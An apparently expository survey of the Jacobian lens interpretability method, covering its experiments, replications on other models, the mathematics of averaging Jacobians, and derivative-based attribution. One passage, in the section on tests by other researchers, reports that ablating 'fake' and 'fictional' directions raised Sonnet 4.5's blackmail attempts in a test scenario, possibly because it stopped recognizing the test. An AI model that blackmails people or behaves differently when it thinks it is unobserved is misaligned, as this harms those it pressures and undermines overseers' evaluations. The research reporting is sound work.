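In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in Spanish or another language. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often across tasks. When the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer, with Victor Hugo replacing Gabriel García Márquez as the author. When the model had to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect, and it kept writing in fluent Spanish. So a word in the readout may play no part in the model's current task.

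The lens can also miss a quantity that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of line length, but the readouts contained almost no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model how long the line was, and changing those numbers changed its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results to mean that flexible reasoning uses the lens's directions but automatic processing doesn't. They compare the directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have experiences. The experiments used only eight passages for language and eleven for line width. Even so, they show that something's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't computing it.

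### Predicting the next token

Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens's next-token predictions are further from the model's own than those of the uncorrected logit lens. The tuned lens's predictions are the closest at every depth, as we would expect from its training.

Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal or drive the computation behind it. Their comparison of the lenses supports this for early layers. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens has a matrix close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from its constant term. It predicts better there by learning which tokens are likely in general, whatever the particular activation is.

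Wang and Reid make a similar argument from Qwen3.6-27B. With 39 layers between the activation and the target, the lens's top token matched the model's in only 2% of cases. Yet on the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the same matrix still put "Italy" at the top of the readout. They conclude that overall agreement with the output does not test whether a lens is usable. Instead, they require that a readout raise a known concept well above chance and that its direction work in an intervention. The Italy example, however, is a single prompt.

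This defence is reasonable, but it means researchers can't judge the lens by comparing its readouts with the model's output, which they could do on any text. They have to rely instead on prompts where they already know the intermediate concept, and these may be easier than the cases where they most need the lens.

### Changing the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues tried many variants of the lens on Sonnet 4.5 and scored them on the recovery and ablation tests. The choice of variant made little difference overall.

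- **Target layer.** The default for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made readouts noisier.
- **Attention.** A small change to an activation can alter which positions later layers attend to. Holding the attention pattern fixed during differentiation sometimes increased the effect of ablation.
- **Averaging.** Jacobians from some positions and prompts are much larger than the rest. Taking the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean gave similar scores, so a few extreme Jacobians are probably not responsible for the lens's success.
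- **Text.** Going beyond the ten prompts that already beat both rivals brought only modest gains. Leaving out the first few positions of each prompt made no meaningful difference.

Ten prompts contain more than 80,000 pairs of positions, so the sample is larger than it sounds. The checks show that the lens doesn't depend on one particular way of building it, but they don't show that the average resembles the Jacobian at any particular position. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that averaging over all positions combines ones where the model does very different things.

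Including later positions seems to matter more. Nanda, who reviewed the work for Anthropic, noted that versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, and concluded that most of the advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. For example, after "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come later.

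### Tests by other researchers

Nanda and two collaborators reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted to only 25 prompts. Nanda considered the swaps on multi-step questions the most compelling evidence that models store intermediate results in directions the lens can find. One rival explanation is that "France" and "Paris" share a general "Frenchness" direction, so the model never needs France as a separate step. In Anthropic's models, swapping intermediates and swapping answers work at different depths, which counts against this explanation. On some Qwen prompts, however, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

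Nanda was more sceptical of experiments that ablate words and then let the model write freely. In one, Gurnee and colleagues removed lens vectors such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may have stopped recognizing the test, but the ablation may also have just kept it from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. Overall, Nanda thinks the lens is good for generating hypotheses and less good for confirming them.

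In a small replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. On 60 new prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also gave lower probabilities to each of the next five tokens in the text. Refitting the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small with 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the result.

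In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) fixed their hypotheses and layers before collecting test data. A model first completed a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the model completed the statement again. Nobody named the country. For cases where the model adopted the majority's answer, Ni and Zou measured how often the country was still among the top 100 tokens of each lens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control.

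Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They inserted falsehoods into questions, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" For the 29 cases in which the model went along with the falsehood, they looked for the true answer among the top ten tokens. In 25 of these cases, they also removed the direction of the false word and checked whether the true answer came back.

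| Model | Measure | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Unstated concept in top 100, minus control | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Same | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Minerva-7B | True answer in top 10 | 25 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Minerva-7B | True answer restored by ablation | 13 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| GPT-2 small | Layers where the lens ranks the next token higher | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
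| GPT-2 medium | Same | 1 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

In a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, Ni and Zou found almost no trace of the concept with the Jacobian lens (0.03).

### Size, metric or fitting?

The choice of metric explains most of the conflict with the GPT-2 replication. That replication measured next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens also does worst on that test in Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't show that small models are different. The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, since Belrose and colleagues had already found that it works reasonably well there. The failure on the next five tokens is harder to explain, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to capture effects on later words. But without an intercept its probabilities are not calibrated, and the words a model is disposed to produce across many contexts may differ from those that follow in a particular text.

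The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens also depends on the threshold. In Minerva, the four true answers that only the Jacobian lens found were at rank 8 or 9 in its list and between 17 and 21 in the logit lens's. With a cut-off at 25 instead of 10, the two lenses would have tied. The difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.125$), and couldn't have been with only four cases on which the lenses disagreed. Ni and Zou similarly report that without the top-100 threshold, the logit lens also ranked the original concept above the control, by about as much as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B and by slightly more in Gemma. A person who reads only the top of a list would still benefit from the Jacobian lens, but much of the same information was further down the logit lens's list.

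The comparison also depends on which layers are tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens has its clearest advantage between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, and that the two lenses converge after that. Davide and Collovà took their main measurements between 61% and 94%, where we would expect little difference between the lenses. This may also explain why ablation worked equally well with either lens in Minerva but not in Anthropic's models. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the logit lens is largely useless for interventions. The Minerva result suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for later layers.

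For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens had beaten the logit lens on a separate set of facts, so they were testing whether an existing advantage survived social pressure. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at the logit lens, which makes Gemma the fairest comparison. The two lenses scored nearly the same when Gemma answered alone (0.82 and 0.78), and a large gap appeared only after Gemma gave in to the pressure.

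Model size doesn't explain the pattern in the table. The strongest result came from a model with four billion parameters, although it rests on only about 50 cases in which that model gave in. The 27-billion-parameter model from the same family scored far lower, and Llama, with eight billion, scored close to zero. Size may still matter for models as small as GPT-2, which has at most 355 million parameters in these tests and may do too little multi-step reasoning to have many intermediate concepts to find.

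The way the Jacobian lens is fitted affects its results in GPT-2. Leaving the first 32 positions of each prompt out of the average improved the lens's typical rank for the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, whereas Gurnee and colleagues saw no benefit from leaving out early positions in Sonnet 4.5. A separate study of GPT-2 medium found that a few directions in the matrix were about ten times as strong as the main path through the residual stream and favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Blending the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$, improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12 the blend scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens alone. So the averaged Jacobian contained some useful information about GPT-2, but the raw matrix weighted it wrongly.

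An intermediate-concept test on GPT-2 would help separate the remaining explanations. Researchers would need to choose steps simple enough for the model to perform, such as recognizing the language of a text, and score the raw and blended lenses on the same prompts.

### Missing words, unclear readouts and early layers

The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", where a readout of "photo" alone could mean many things. Which concepts have their own token depends on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", and Nanda's team found them in readouts on ambiguous sentences. A similar state in a model without such tokens might go unnoticed.

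This limit may account for some of the failed swaps. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in the readout before the swap. Countries were strongest in the readout and swapped most reliably, while number words were weakest. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match any token.

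Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they are related. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from it which belongs to which. At some positions the top tokens make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, concepts that have no token of their own, or real content that people fail to recognize. They have not measured how often this happens.

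In roughly the first third of the network, almost every readout is noise. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may fail to carry such content across so many layers. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that the model's processing changes where the readouts become meaningful. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the activations without using the lens. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped from one country's pattern to the other's. This shows that the model starts to settle on one interpretation there, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty.

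Wang and Reid found a case where a lens missed content that was present. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens that targeted the end of the fourth pass read out only punctuation throughout the first three. When they targeted the end of each pass instead, meaningful words appeared from the second pass onwards. Ouro is unusual because its training makes the state at the end of every pass predict the next token, and each new pass then re-encodes that state. But *R-Lens* read out "Japan" at layer 2 with its modified matrix, which suggests that early layers in ordinary transformers can also contain more than the original lens shows.

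## Which effects survive averaging, and which cancel?

An effect survives averaging if it is large and points the same way in most of the contexts and later positions being averaged. Effects that keep changing direction cancel, however strong they are. Ostrow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the Jacobian lens and tested it on small transformers.

### Averaging rotations

Two small matrices are enough to show how much averaging can destroy. One rotates every vector in the plane by 60° and the other rotates it by −60°. Their average is

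$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.87\\ 0.87 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.87\\ -0.87 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating a vector in the plane by 60° or −60° preserves its length, but the average of the two rotation matrices halves its length and leaves its direction unchanged. For rotations of 90° and −90°, the average is the zero matrix.

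The same problem arises in robotics when engineers average orientations. Khan, Ye and Chirikjian (2025), in *Means of Random Variables in Lie Groups*, note that the ordinary average of rotations is generally not a rotation. One remedy is to replace it with the nearest rotation. For 60° and −60°, that is a rotation by 0°, which resembles neither original. For 90° and −90°, no single rotation is nearest. Multiplying the ordinary average by a vector still gives the average of the rotated vectors, so the ordinary average passes the average-effect test. The mean Jacobian passes it for the same reason.

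### Mean and individual Jacobians in four language models

Ostrow and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They took 96 passages from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, news, poems and recipes. At eight positions in each passage, they computed the Jacobian from the middle of the network to the last block, one token later. This gave 768 matrices per model, which they compared with the average matrix for that model.

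Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs along its strongest direction, its next strongest, and so on. In all four models, the mean Jacobian's singular values and its strongest input and output directions differed markedly from those of the individual Jacobians.

This confirms that the average is not a typical Jacobian, but the evidence is two-dimensional plots, which don't show how much of any particular effect was lost. Also, whenever matrices vary, their average must differ from at least some of them. The average of the two 60° rotations has singular values of 0.5, while the originals have singular values of 1. To find out which effects survive, we have to follow one direction at a time.

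### Three factors

Suppose we push the residual stream at some layer and position along a unit vector $v$. In context $c$, the response at the last layer $\tau$ tokens later is $K(c,\tau)\,v$, where $K(c,\tau)$ is the Jacobian between those two points. Averaging the response over the lags $\tau = 1, \dots, H$ within one context gives $G_c v$. Averaging that over contexts gives $J_H v$, the mean Jacobian's response.

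Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities:

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)\,v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)\,v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|J_H v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response, whatever its direction. Lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the share of that size left after averaging over later positions within each context. Context coherence $\rho_c$ is the share left after averaging over contexts as well. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

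When we multiply the three, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

$$a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v) = \|J_H v\|$$

For example, suppose the response is a single number and there are two contexts and two lags.

| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Context B | −6 | 2 | −2 |

The average size is $(4+4+6+2)/4 = 4$. Averaging over lags leaves responses of sizes 4 and 2 with opposite signs. Their mean size is 3, so lag coherence is $3/4 = 0.75$. The final average is $(4-2)/2 = 1$, so context coherence is $1/3$. Multiplying the average size by both coherences gives $4 \times 0.75 \times 1/3 = 1$, so three quarters of the average size has cancelled.

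The order of averaging affects how the loss divides between the two coherences. If we average over contexts before lags, the intermediate averages are −1 and 3, and each coherence is 0.5. The product is still 1. A low context coherence is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the order.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any network and any data. Its advantage over the explanation of the lens based on Stein's lemma is that it requires no assumption about how activations are distributed. But because it always holds, it can't be evidence for anything unless someone predicts the factors in advance.

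Context coherence can be high even when the size of a direction's effect varies widely between contexts. If a direction produces a response of 10 in 1% of contexts and none in the rest, nothing cancels, so its context coherence is a perfect 1. The consistency ratio introduced earlier, which compares the squared mean response with the mean squared response, would be only 0.01. Coherence falls only when effects point in different directions, but the consistency ratio also falls when they differ in size, so it is the measure to use for testing whether a direction has the same effect in every context.

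The formula ranks directions in the residual stream, but users of the lens read tokens. Ostrow and colleagues show that each token's lens vector is a weighted sum of the mean Jacobian's singular directions. The weight on each direction is its strength in the mean Jacobian times its alignment with the token's row of the unembedding, so a strong direction that aligns with no token's row contributes to no readout.

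### Why any direction is coherent

The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a network has coherent directions, but in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that training should produce them for widely used concepts. Many parts of a network may write "basketball" to the residual stream and many others may read it, which works best if they all use the same direction. A concept that only one later component reads need not use a shared direction, so averaging would be more likely to lose it.

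There is some evidence that training aligns Jacobians. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 30 language models, one block at a time. In trained models, the strongest input and output directions of one Jacobian often also fitted the Jacobians at other layers and tokens. Untrained models generally showed no such alignment. The alignment was strong for a token's effect on its own later state, but varied from pair to pair for one token's effect on another.

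That variation matters because much of the lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from effects on later tokens. Aubry and colleagues also compared only single blocks, so their result doesn't show how well responses agree across unrelated texts after dozens of layers.

The architecture also adds coherence, because the residual stream's direct path to the last layer is identical in every context. The Jacobian lens includes this path, but Ostrow and colleagues leave it out by starting their average one token later. Their coherence values are therefore probably lower than the lens's would be.

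### A task with adjustable factors

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a task that let them change one factor at a time. They used a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying state changes step by step and is only partly visible. Its three independent hidden variables each occupy one of several places on a ring. At each step, a variable usually moves a fixed number of places around the ring, sometimes with a little jitter, and otherwise jumps to a random place. The probability that it doesn't jump is its persistence. One token in five reveals where all three variables are and the rest are blank, so predicting the next token requires working out where the variables have moved since the last reveal.

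The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, which updates the probability of each hidden state after every token. It is simple enough to differentiate by hand. For a variable with persistence $\lambda$ that turns by an angle $\theta$ per step, the effect of one observation on the filter's prediction $\tau$ tokens later is

$$K(\tau) = \alpha^{\tau+1}, \qquad \alpha = \lambda\, k\, e^{i\theta}$$

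until the next reveal, and zero after it. The constant $k$ accounts for the jitter. Each extra token shrinks the effect by a factor of $|\alpha|$ and rotates it by $\theta$.

Persistence controls the magnitude of an effect, because an observation of a persistent variable stays useful for longer. Lag coherence depends on how the variable moves around the ring. On a ring of eight places, a variable that moves four places per step switches to the opposite side each time, so its effects on successive tokens have opposite signs.

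To study context coherence, the researchers used two-state variables and added a "key" to each token. The key specifies whether the next token shows the variable's true state or the opposite one. If the key reverses the state shown half the time, the same observation raises a prediction in half of contexts and lowers it in the other half, like the gate with even odds.

| What varies | Values | Factor affected | Predicted values |
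|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Places moved per step, out of 8 | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| How often the key reverses the state | 0%, 12.5%, 50% | Context coherence | 1, 0.75, 0 |

The magnitudes in the table are sums over later tokens, not averages, but this doesn't change their ranking. The other two factors stay constant in each experiment, except that moving two places per step also lowers context coherence slightly, to 0.945.

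Ostrow and colleagues then trained eight two-layer transformers for each experiment, which predicted the next token about as well as the Bayes filter. They computed each transformer's mean Jacobian and checked which hidden variable each of the Jacobian's strongest directions matched.

### Where the theory holds

The theory's predictions closely matched the Bayes filter, as expected, since they come from the filter's equations. For the transformers, Ostrow and colleagues predicted only the order of the variables, because a transformer outputs token scores, not probabilities of hidden states.

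When persistence varied, the mean Jacobian ranked the variables in the predicted order in every transformer. When movement varied, it did so in every transformer at the token embeddings, and in all but one between the two layers. The order also matched the prediction when the key varied, although the results were noisier.

A harder test sets two factors against each other. One variable stays still but has low persistence, while the other is persistent but moves. Combining the three factors for the Bayes filter gives the strength of each variable in the mean Jacobian:

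$$\sigma = \frac{|\alpha|\,r}{|1 - r\,e^{i\theta}|}, \qquad r = 0.8\,|\alpha|$$

Here 0.8 is the probability that a token is blank. If the moving variable has a persistence of 0.95 and turns by 45° per token, the formula predicts that the still variable becomes the stronger one once its persistence exceeds 0.77. If the moving variable turns by 180° per token, more of its effect cancels, and this threshold falls to 0.58.

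Across 220 trained transformers, the filter switched within about 0.07 of the predicted points, too early at one layer and too late at the other. That error is considerable compared with the range the theory is meant to explain, 0.58 to 0.77, although Ostrow and colleagues call it a small bias. Still, the transformers traded persistence against movement roughly as predicted.

### Where the transformer departs from it

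The theory's predictions differ most from the transformers' values for context coherence. The theory predicts a value of zero for the variable that the key reverses half the time, but the transformers' values were much higher. For the more coherent variables, the transformers' values were lower than predicted.

Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that doesn't depend on context, and speculate that this could be a basic mechanism for processing symbols. Such a bias would help averaging, since fewer gates would cancel out.

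One simpler explanation is that a transformer may already have used the key to undo the reversal between the two layers. The residual stream would then contain the variable's true state, whose effect on later predictions no longer depends on the key. This would be the kind of bias that Ostrow and colleagues describe only in the weak sense that the transformer had finished part of the task.

This can't explain the high value at the token embeddings, because the relevant key is in the previous token. The problem there may be how the researchers found the variable's direction. They describe fitting directions to the hidden states, but when the key reverses the state half the time, the current token alone carries no information about the true state. A direction fitted to that token's embedding would be mostly noise, mixed with features that do have consistent effects. Even a small contribution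 from those features can raise context coherence. For example, if a push has a sign-flipping effect of size 1 and a constant side effect of size 0.5 at right angles to it, context coherence is 0.45 instead of 0.

Such mixing is plausible because, in the same experiment, several of the mean Jacobian's strong directions corresponded to the key itself or to whether the current token revealed the variables. A better test would push along the difference between the embeddings of two tokens that differ only in the reversed variable.

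The experiments also provide little evidence about how coherent directions are in large models. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models on easy tasks, and they did not measure the three factors in the four language models.

### Lenses tuned to other frequencies

Averaging over later tokens acts as a low-pass filter, keeping effects that are steady from one token to the next and removing those that alternate. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on one subject while working on something else, and the lens showed that subject. Ostrow and colleagues argue that the subject survived averaging because it was present and coherent at every position. But lag coherence describes how a change at one position affects later ones, and a concept can be present at every position without having that property, so the experiment only loosely supports their theory.

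A small change to the average makes it select effects that vary at a chosen rate:

$$J_H^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}K(c,\tau)$$

With $\omega = 0$, this is the ordinary average. With $\omega = \pi$, the weights alternate between −1 and +1, so an effect that reverses sign at every token adds up instead of cancelling. "Frequency" here means how quickly an effect changes along the text, not how common a word is.

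In the ring task, each variable was strongest in the lens whose $\omega$ matched its rotation rate, but the published result comes from a single training run. Ostrow and colleagues propose using such lenses to find fast-changing information such as syntax, which the ordinary lens may average away. They have not yet tried this on a language model.

### Strong directions with little variance

A direction can be strong in the mean Jacobian yet account for almost none of the variation in the activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions. A push along $e_1$ always has the same effect, of size $s$. A push along $e_2$ has an effect of the same size, but its sign depends on context and alternates from token to token. The effects of $e_2$ therefore cancel in the mean Jacobian, and only the effect of $e_1$ remains.

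None of this depends on how much the activations vary along each direction. If the variance is $\beta$ along $e_1$ and 1 along $e_2$, the selected direction accounts for $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total variance. Varying $\beta$ can move this share anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing any of the Jacobians.

Ostrow and colleagues present this proof as consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens's directions cover less than a tenth of activation variance. The proof would be equally consistent with nine tenths, so it shows only that a small share is no objection to the lens, and gives no reason to expect a small share.

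The proof supports calling lens directions important only in the sense that pushing along them has a consistent effect. When $\beta = 0.01$, the discarded direction $e_2$ accounts for 99% of the variation in the output, because activations vary so much more along it. The selected direction $e_1$ is better for steering the model with the same push everywhere, but $e_2$ better explains why the output differs between two ordinary prompts. A claim that the model relies on lens directions in ordinary text therefore needs separate evidence, such as the ablations and swaps.

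### A few position pairs carry most of the energy

The mean Jacobian also combines responses of very different sizes. Yan and colleagues measured these sizes in Qwen3-8B using "Jacobian energy", the squared size of the Jacobian from one position at a given layer to the same or a later position at the last layer.

A small share of position pairs carried most of the energy, which became more concentrated in later layers. The high-energy pairs formed two patterns. In one, which Yan and colleagues call "short horizons", the source and target were the same or neighbouring positions. In the other, a single position affected many later ones or received effects from many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues link this pattern to "sparse concepts", meaning that a few critical words have wide influence.

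Some of that second pattern may come from position rather than concepts, because a position can have wide influence just by being early. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives how influence varies with position in an untrained transformer, where each position attends equally to itself and everything before it. In a text of 128 tokens, the first position receives a total attention weight of about 5.4 from all positions, and the last receives less than 0.01.

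Yan and colleagues conclude that a minority of pairs dominates the average, but squaring the Jacobians' sizes exaggerates that minority's share. If 1% of pairs have Jacobians of size 10 and the rest have size 1, that 1% accounts for half the total squared size but contributes at most about 9% of the mean. Gurnee and colleagues got similar scores using medians, which also suggests that a minority doesn't dominate the average.

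Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from only the highest-energy pairs, using 200 texts. They scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, working back from the last, had the correct next token at the top.

| Position pairs used | Concept count, six tasks | Concept count, multi-step facts | Layers with correct next token |
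|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 | 15.6 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the average concept count by almost a fifth, with most of the gain coming from translation, order of operations and typos. Every energy filter lowered the count at least slightly on multi-step facts, which provide some of the best evidence that the model uses what the lens shows. This may be because energy filters favour effects within one position, especially in later layers, while effects between different positions did better alone on multi-step facts, as the last two rows show.

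The concept count also rises when a lens shows the same concept in more places, even if it finds no new concepts. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

Filtering loses the one guarantee that the mean Jacobian had, and these scores can't measure that loss. The full average correctly predicts the average effect of a small push applied at every position, but an average over the top 10% of pairs predicts the effect only for those pairs. The filtered average may be better for reading concepts, but it describes the network only at its most sensitive points.

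### Does the average still describe the model?

Even without filtering, the average depends on which texts go into it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, built one Jacobian lens from 100 English texts and another from 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens read out "London" and the Chinese lens read out "伦敦" (London).

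| Lenses compared | Model | Prompts with different top tokens, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | Qwen3.5-9B | 51–80% |
| English and Chinese | Ministral-3-8B | 64–100% |
| Two English or two Chinese | Ministral-3-8B | 1–10% |

Tripling the number of texts made little difference to the disagreement between languages in Qwen, so a small sample isn't the cause. A push towards a concept probably favours English words in English text and Chinese words in Chinese text. The effects agree within each language, so averaging within one language preserves them. Averaging across languages can shrink them. If two effects of equal size are at right angles, their average is only 71% as long as either.

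A lens can therefore look very stable without being general. *JLD* (2026), which applies a Jacobian lens to an image model, reports that lenses built from separate halves of a 100-image set each overlapped the full lens by about 0.95, where 1 means identical. This shows that the sample was large enough for images of that kind. Like the comparison between two English lenses, it doesn't test other kinds of input, and *JLD* gives instructions for refitting the lens to new domains.

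The averages for different languages do have something in common. He et al. split the rows of the unembedding into features that different tokens, such as "London" and "伦敦", can share. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature still contributed most to both tokens' scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. In those cases, the two lenses seem to have produced different words for the same concept.

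Gurnee and colleagues took English words in the readouts of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English. The comparison weakens that inference considerably, because the language of the readout depends partly on the texts used to build the lens. "London" in a readout is better evidence that the model represents the city than that it represents the city in English.

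## Can the derivative mislead even before it is averaged?

A derivative can be correct for tiny changes and still give the wrong idea of what an input does. If this happens in every case, averaging can't repair it. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, and both derivatives are zero. Yet setting both inputs to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. If every example in a population is above the cap, the mean Jacobian is zero too, however many examples a researcher collects.

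A function that has gone flat in this way is saturated. Its zero derivatives are correct, since small changes to the inputs don't change the output. Even setting $x_1$ alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, because $x_2$ is enough to reach the cap. A zero derivative misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the function doesn't use the input.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, looks for the missing slope between the input and a reference point called the baseline. It averages the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies by the distance each input moved:

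$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The path in the example starts at a baseline of (0, 0) and runs through the points $(t, t)$. Both derivatives are 1 until $t = 1/2$, where the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that, so each input gets 1/2. The two halves add up to the total change in output, as they always do with this method, because adding up the slopes along a path gives that change.

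The attributions depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), they are 1/3 for $x_1$ and 1/6 for $x_2$. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), both are zero, because the output there is already at the cap. An attribution of 1/2 is also only one input's share of the change in output when both inputs change together. It doesn't predict the effect of lowering $x_1$ to 0 by itself, which leaves the output unchanged.

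The mean Jacobian averages derivatives at inputs the network receives, while integrated gradients uses points between a baseline and the input, which the network may never receive. This may be a disadvantage in language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ranked the tokens of a passage by their influence on the next token, replaced the most influential 5, 10 or 20 percent with vectors of zeros, and measured the fall in the log probability of the correct answer. In Llama-3.2 3B, on passages that end in a hard-to-guess word, the average fall was 0.67 with integrated gradients, 1.12 to 1.17 with methods that use a single derivative, and 0.23 when the tokens were chosen at random. The other three models showed the same pattern.

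So saturation didn't stop single derivatives from picking out important tokens. But the test measures only which tokens rank highest, and a method can rank tokens well while getting the size of every effect wrong.

### Where transformers flatten out

Attention saturates when one position receives nearly all the weight. If only one position's match score with the current token changes, its attention weight follows a logistic curve. Suppose the weight is 0.99 and the score drops by 9.2. The weight falls to 0.01, but the derivative at the starting point predicts a fall only to 0.90. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* notes that the curve's flatness near saturation can also weaken the effect of changes to the network weights that produce the match scores.

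Normalization layers discard a vector's overall size. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and so does dividing (6, 8) by its length. The derivative in the direction of the input vector is therefore zero at every input, even though that vector determines the whole output.

The derivative also mispredicts the effect of large changes in other directions. Setting the first coordinate of (3, 4) to zero changes the normalized output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), so the two coordinates change by −0.6 and +0.2. The derivative predicts −0.38 and +0.29.

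The third place is the MLP, where many recent models multiply a gate by a value, both computed from the same residual stream. Let $y = a \cdot b$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$. The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 5 and 2. Multiplying each derivative by its input and adding the results gives 20, twice the actual output, as with $x \cdot x$. This sum overstates the effect of removing both factors because it counts the product once for each factor, not because the function has a plateau.

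### Predicting the effect of a replacement

Researchers often want to know which parts of a model are responsible for an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure the change in the output. Each replacement takes another run, and a 70-billion-parameter model processing 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

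Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates all the replacements from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. If an activation has the value $a$ on the first prompt and $a + \delta$ on the second, and $M$ is the output of interest, the estimate is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

This applies a first-order Taylor expansion to a change that may be large. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found two ways this approximation misses important components of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

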